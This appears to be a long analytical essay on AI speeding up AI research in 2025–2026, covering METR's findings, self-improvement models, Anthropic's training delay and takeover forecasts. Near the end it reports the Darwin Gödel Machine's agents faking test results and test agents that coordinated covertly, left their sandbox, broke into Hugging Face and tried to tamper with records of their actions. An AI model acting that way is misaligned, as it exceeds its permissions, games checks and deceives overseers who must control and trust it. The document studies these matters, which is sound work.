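Anthropic certainly had more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending also covers serving customers, and a steady fourfold annual rise would not by itself explain why progress sped up in one particular year. Tadepalli's argument requires that computing for experiments grew faster than before. It also assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for each one, when customers wanted them too.

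Tadepalli's objection also depends on what "caused by AI" means. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then AI set off the whole increase, and 80 per cent may still be right. But the chips were necessary, so limiting them would slow the company down. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours rules restricting computing power for research. Better public data would help. In September, Anthropic proposed that AI developers disclose three things, including how they divide up their computing power.

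Both objections reduce the share of the speedup attributed to AI, and therefore the uplift that Cotra inferred, but neither implies that progress is no faster than before.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

METR's analysis fits one rate to the period before October 2025 and another to the period after, so it can show that the pace rose but not whether it is still rising. Cotra warns in the subtitle of her post that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

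METR had taken up the question in July 2026, when Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote an entry for its *Notes* called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It presents a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and asks whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself. A simple model of this kind supposes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips for experiments is fixed. Let *A* stand for how good methods are, so that doubling *A* halves the computing needed for a given result. Three quantities then decide the outcome:

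- Each doubling of *A* multiplies research labour by 2^*s*.
- Research effort rises with labour to the power *α*.
- After each doubling of *A*, the next one takes 2^*β* times as much effort.

Together they give

growth rate of methods ∝ *A*^(*αs* − *β*)

Progress speeds up if *αs* is larger than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that *α* is 0.5. If each doubling of *A* also doubles research labour, effort rises by a factor of 1.41, and progress speeds up only if the next doubling takes less than 1.41 times as much effort as the last. If each doubling of *A* quadruples research labour, effort doubles, and progress speeds up as long as the next doubling takes less than twice as much effort.

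The three quantities correspond to the three steps of Davidson's loop. Davidson went through what METR's findings implied for each:

1. **More capable models supply more labour.** A moderate rise in the index had brought a large rise in useful research labour, so this step looked much stronger than Davidson had thought.
2. **More labour adds to total effort.** Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running short of chips for experiments. This counts against economists who expected a shortage to stop any acceleration early, but a shortage could still come later, and Davidson had always found that version more plausible.
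3. **More effort yields better models.** Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making gains easier, so each unit of effort had brought more than expected. Davidson thought this a smaller change if AI labour explained most of the acceleration.

Davidson concluded that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, and that an explosion afterwards had become moderately more likely but was "far from inevitable". In a revised version, he added that it was unclear whether the speed-up came from coding, better performance at research or something else.

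Some people doubt that AI caused the speed-up. Davidson points out that if they are right and progress doubled without much AI labour, then ordinary effort brought unusually large gains, so the third step must be stronger than they had thought. Tadepalli's objection does weaken the second step, because if chips for experiments increased along with labour, the doubling is no evidence that labour can speed up progress without more chips.

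According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no clear obstacle that would keep progress from speeding up further in the coming year. This finding is limited because it covers only a year, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and it may partly depend on the company's expectation that it would keep buying chips. The simple model above holds the number of chips fixed, and that case determines whether AI could cause an explosion by itself.

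The model also assumes that AI does all the research, but at Anthropic in October 2026 it did not. As long as people still choose most of the experiments, their time limits how fast the feedback loop can go, as Amdahl's law implies. There is therefore much better evidence that AI is helping to improve AI than that this would lead to runaway progress.

### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR published two more measurements that November, neither using Anthropic's index. On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models could handle tasks of about an hour. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now had time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they were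 also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

A doubling every 3.6 months means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year. METR's original 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so the trend is now roughly twice as fast, which is close to the estimate for Anthropic. But the same paper said the trend might already have sped up in 2024. That timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation better than METR's, because AI wrote very little of the companies' code in 2024.

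The second measurement is of pretraining loss at OpenAI, for which lower is better. In November the company published the loss, measured as log-perplexity, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on the same code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If the published figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

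A sevenfold change is much larger than any change in the capability scores, and it may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, when the line bends, as combining the results of two years of research. OpenAI could then have used chips that its earlier models had left idle to make several larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks it should be accepted unless another explanation fits the evidence better, and that METR should have included it.

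This is the same kind of objection as nostalgebraist's. One company may have caught up in reinforcement learning and the other in pretraining, and in both cases a backlog of human work could look like an acceleration caused by AI. A backlog runs out, so gw's explanation will be much harder to defend if OpenAI's loss is still falling this fast in late 2027.

Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own also show no break as sharp as the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December on this gap. METR hypothesizes that the gap may exist because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at greater length.

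### The November delay

On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

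As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This acts directly on the feedback loop by postponing when a model starts helping to build its successor. It also gives staff two weeks to examine the model before it has much influence on the next one. Waiting sets research back only slightly. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the previous one did, two weeks without it means losing about three days of progress.

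These were one company's decisions, and its competitors did not have to follow them. That month, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed that companies each adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, something AI companies rarely do.

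In a December post, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because most research computing goes into experiments rather than final training runs, and the experiments continued.

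## Why the cases were read as productivity gains

Companies and journalists discussed AI's part in building AI in terms of hours saved, money and jobs for most of the time between Copilot's launch in 2021 and Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had delayed a training run. The table compares nine cases by the early writers' conditions and the companies' thresholds.

| Case | Rung | Measure | Who announced it, and to whom | Stated condition met | Response |
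|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and Copilot, 2021 | 1 | Programming problems solved | OpenAI and GitHub, to researchers and programmers | Solomonoff's, on a generous reading | OpenAI listed hazards; GitHub launched the product |
| Google's code share, from October 2024 | 1, later 2 | Share of new code | Sundar Pichai, to investors and customers | Solomonoff's, where the code was for AI | Google later preferred other measures of productivity |
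| The 90 per cent forecast, March 2025 | 2, if it came true | Share of code | Dario Amodei, to a think tank | None yet | Journalists and researchers checked the figure |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | 3 | Training time and computing saved | Google DeepMind, to researchers and the public | Solomonoff's | Google used it widely and later sold access |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, May 2025 | 3, with a little of 4 | Benchmark scores | Its developers, to other researchers | Solomonoff's, and part of Yudkowsky's | The team isolated the agents and recorded their changes |
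| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 2 to 3 | Staff accounts and benchmark scores | OpenAI, to customers | Solomonoff's, but not OpenAI's High level | OpenAI released it |
| Anthropic's report, June 2026 | 3, and 4 within limits | Merged code, staff estimates and research tests | Anthropic, to the public and lawmakers | Solomonoff's | Anthropic asked for the option of a verified pause |
| METR's assessment, 5 November 2026 | 4, perhaps some of 5 | Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | METR, to the public | Plausibly Anthropic's threshold | The AI Futures Project called for a pause or slowdown |
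| Anthropic's prospectus, 10 November 2026 | The same | Overall progress and forecasts for future models | Anthropic, to investors | Anthropic's threshold | Anthropic delayed a training run later that month |

Eric Schmidt's warning of December 2024, read loosely, also covers every later case in which AI helped to improve AI.

### What researchers said when asked

Some researchers were much more worried than the announcements suggested. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve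 itself recursively.

Seventeen interviewees described a path from programming assistants to systems that do research by themselves. Coding ability was the most common concrete milestone, mentioned in eight interviews. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

These counts don't show what AI researchers in general believed. The team invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts, so people who took the subject seriously were probably more likely to take part. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers. They described a field with a history of failed promises, and some pointed out that AI companies need to impress investors.

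In July 2025, Toner and colleagues organised a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They write that some observers see AI research tools as mundane, like using a spreadsheet instead of paper, while others see the beginning of the feedback loop that Good described. Despite this disagreement, workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should prepare for it.

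Participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the research, making it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive.
- **Fizzle:** automation continues, but each improvement contributes too little to the next, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law:** the tasks AI can't do hold back overall progress.
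- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over tasks, but people keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work from them.

All four predict that AI will write a growing share of the code, so someone who expected a fizzle could see Google's share rise from a quarter to three-quarters without changing their mind. Those who expected slow progress could also attribute successes to tasks that were unusually easy to specify and check, while those who expected fast progress could blame a model's failures on poor software tools. A doubled pace of progress is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with an early fizzle.

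### Small steps

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, had expected gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that AI fairly good at improving AI would come before AI very good at it, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano inherited the "gradualist torch" from Robin Hanson.

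Yudkowsky replied that the fairly good version might arrive only a month earlier. In his nuclear comparison, a *k* of 0.999 gives a total of 1,000 times the first gain, while a *k* of 1.001 gives a total without limit. A very small improvement in the AI could raise *k* from below 1 to above 1.

The history of coding tools so far fits Christiano's account better. Each product did somewhat more than the last, and no release marked the point at which AI began to help build AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a similar observation in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune. He said people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. On this view, the only change in 2026 was that people were doing this more.

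Small steps don't explain the reaction to AlphaEvolve, however. It sped up the training of the models it runs on, which was easy to recognise as new, yet much of the coverage was about money and science. The later steps were not small either. AI's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent in about fifteen months.

Christiano's argument also gave no reason for calm. He expected that AI somewhat weaker than the most powerful systems would already have transformed the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the most powerful systems would. Gradual progress would give people more warning only if they treated its early stages as a warning.

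### No shared alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* offers a social explanation for inaction. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not react or report it. A student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so everyone tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting.

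A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. It gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. Yudkowsky thought advanced AI would produce smoke but no alarm, and that smoke "is always going to be arguable". He added that experts are no substitute for an alarm, since even Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. According to the extract in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who wait for a clear sign will at best act too late to help much.

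GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example of this. OpenAI announced that the model had helped to create itself, and Ars Technica could reasonably answer that other software companies used AI in similar ways. The academics Field and colleagues interviewed also resemble the students in the experiment. One PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

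Fear of looking foolish explains much less of the AI companies' behavior. Their researchers told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed recursive improvement and that their leaders encouraged it. The researchers knew their colleagues took the idea seriously, yet most of the companies' announcements were still about productivity.

### Productivity units and commercial audiences

Companies mostly measured AI-written code with metrics that suit any software business, such as hours saved, lines written and AI's share of the code. An hour saved counts the same whether the program runs a shopping site or trains the next model. The Copilot trial, the 90 per cent forecast and Google's figures did not separate these two uses.

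The choice of measure did not determine how people reacted. Anthropic's June report was full of productivity figures, but much of the press led with its warning because Anthropic explained why the gains might be dangerous. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reported benchmark scores instead of productivity and caused little public alarm.

Commercial motives better explain some cases. Pichai gave Google's first figure on an earnings call, and OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex's part in its own development in a product launch. Companies have good reason to tell customers that a product saves time, and little reason to add that it might be the start of something dangerous.

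Anthropic made its clearest admission in a prospectus, a document meant to sell shares. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's assessment also appeared less than two weeks before the planned share sale, which aimed to value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. If investors take it as a promise while others take it as a warning, a company can profit from either reading. Salvaggio goes too far in saying that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, since METR took no payment and reached its own conclusions. However, Anthropic did control which evidence METR could publish.

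### People still choose the direction

The best reason for staying calm was that people still decided what the AI should work on. Salvaggio develops this point by asking what the "self" in self-improvement is. Reinforcement learning makes models very good at tasks that a program can check, such as coding, but this does not show that they are improving at everything else needed to build a successor. The system also needs a way to determine which changes are improvements. Salvaggio expects that, without people or some other source of variety, copies of the same model would converge on the same ideas.

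As evidence, Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed. The experiment is a better test of research judgment than most because nobody had published the answers.

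Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are quickly changing research jobs, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

Human direction can justify calm about the top rung of the ladder, but it does not explain why the calm ended when it did. People were still choosing most of Anthropic's research in November 2026, when METR found that progress there had doubled. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine had proposed its own changes without a person choosing each one, and few people outside the field were alarmed.

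Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University who regard AI as a normal technology, make a more general argument for calm. In *AGI is not a milestone* they argue that no capability threshold has particular significance and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have no immediate impact on the world. They think even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. By this reasoning, no share of AI-written code would be a reason for alarm. They also object to comparisons with nuclear weapons, which they think lead to wrong predictions and bad policies.

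Evidence from ordinary businesses supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen and Stratton, for example, found that coding agents led to more code but not significantly more completed projects. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker inside an AI company. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a developer can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, so progress there could speed up long before the rest of the economy adapts. But Toner and colleagues raise the possibility that such a model would need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in other fields. That would give governments some time to respond.

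### No visible harm, and late thresholds

Before 2026, AI's work on AI had caused no harm that the public would notice. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents faked test results, but only in isolated environments, and the researchers caught them. The incident at Hugging Face was far more serious. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to cybersecurity tests, each supposedly cut off from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

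Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down in September, so visible harm did change the debate. But the agents were taking tests, not building a successor, and the attack is evidence of poor control rather than of self-improvement. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as calling METR's assessment "much bigger" news about AI risk than the attack.

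The explanation that fits the most cases is that the thresholds were set above what the systems had achieved. Solomonoff's was the only early condition that any case clearly met before November 2026, and he had meant it as a milestone. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex against its High level and concluded that it fell short. The companies changed their assessments when AI reached the higher thresholds. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold, and a week later OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High.

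But people chose those thresholds, so the thresholds can't fully explain the calm. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold, the entry-level researcher, when it was struggling to show that Claude had not reached it. Some of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study doubted that any fixed line would work. One, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger. Another expected that crossing a line based on near-term automation would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", and that such a line might prevent useful progress. Participants sceptical of red lines often preferred transparency rules.

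### How the reading changed in 2026

Of the nine cases, Anthropic's June report was the first in which a developer presented its own figures mainly as a warning. The change spread to other companies in September, when Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Fortune, OpenAI announced the same month that it had developed its automated research intern. Fortune also quoted the physicist Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who looked at Anthropic's charts of how much research AI was doing and called the effort "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

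Chan, Winter and colleagues also published their paper that September. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They begin with the fact that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, then discuss whether AI progress could radically accelerate. Google had reported a similar fact to investors as good news.

The paper's argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures the balance between growing AI labour and ideas that get harder to find. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. The paper cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

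These are strong assumptions. The estimates come from limited data, and the evidence is mixed on whether a chip shortage would stop the process. The team also judged that productivity gains were not yet large enough to start an explosion. They still wanted governments to act before one began, by requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and by working out how to constrain an explosion.

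METR's assessment in November changed more minds among people who study AI risk. Häggström collects several reactions from the following week. Cotra reasoned that if AI had gone from having a modest effect on the pace of progress to doubling it in about a year, the next doubling would take six months at the new rate, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks, with the whole series adding up to one year. She called the extrapolation naive because progress must reach a limit, but she expected that limit to be very far away. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and named METR's findings as the main recent evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier for the same reason. These reactions are not independent, because they all rely on METR's findings, and they are all too strong if nostalgebraist's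 explanation of the acceleration is right.

In the same weeks, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano opened the first of his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, on 9 November, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that even the American president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

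Christiano gave shorter-term figures a week later in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and considerably higher if companies proceeded at full speed without precautions. He said the danger had gone from hypothetical to severe. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

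He saw AI progress as gradual, but he now worried that companies would lose a great deal by slowing down during an intelligence explosion, partly because their security was too weak to stop others from stealing the models or the methods behind them. He therefore wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect both. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that "they should stop that right now". The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November did not go that far, since smaller-scale research continued.
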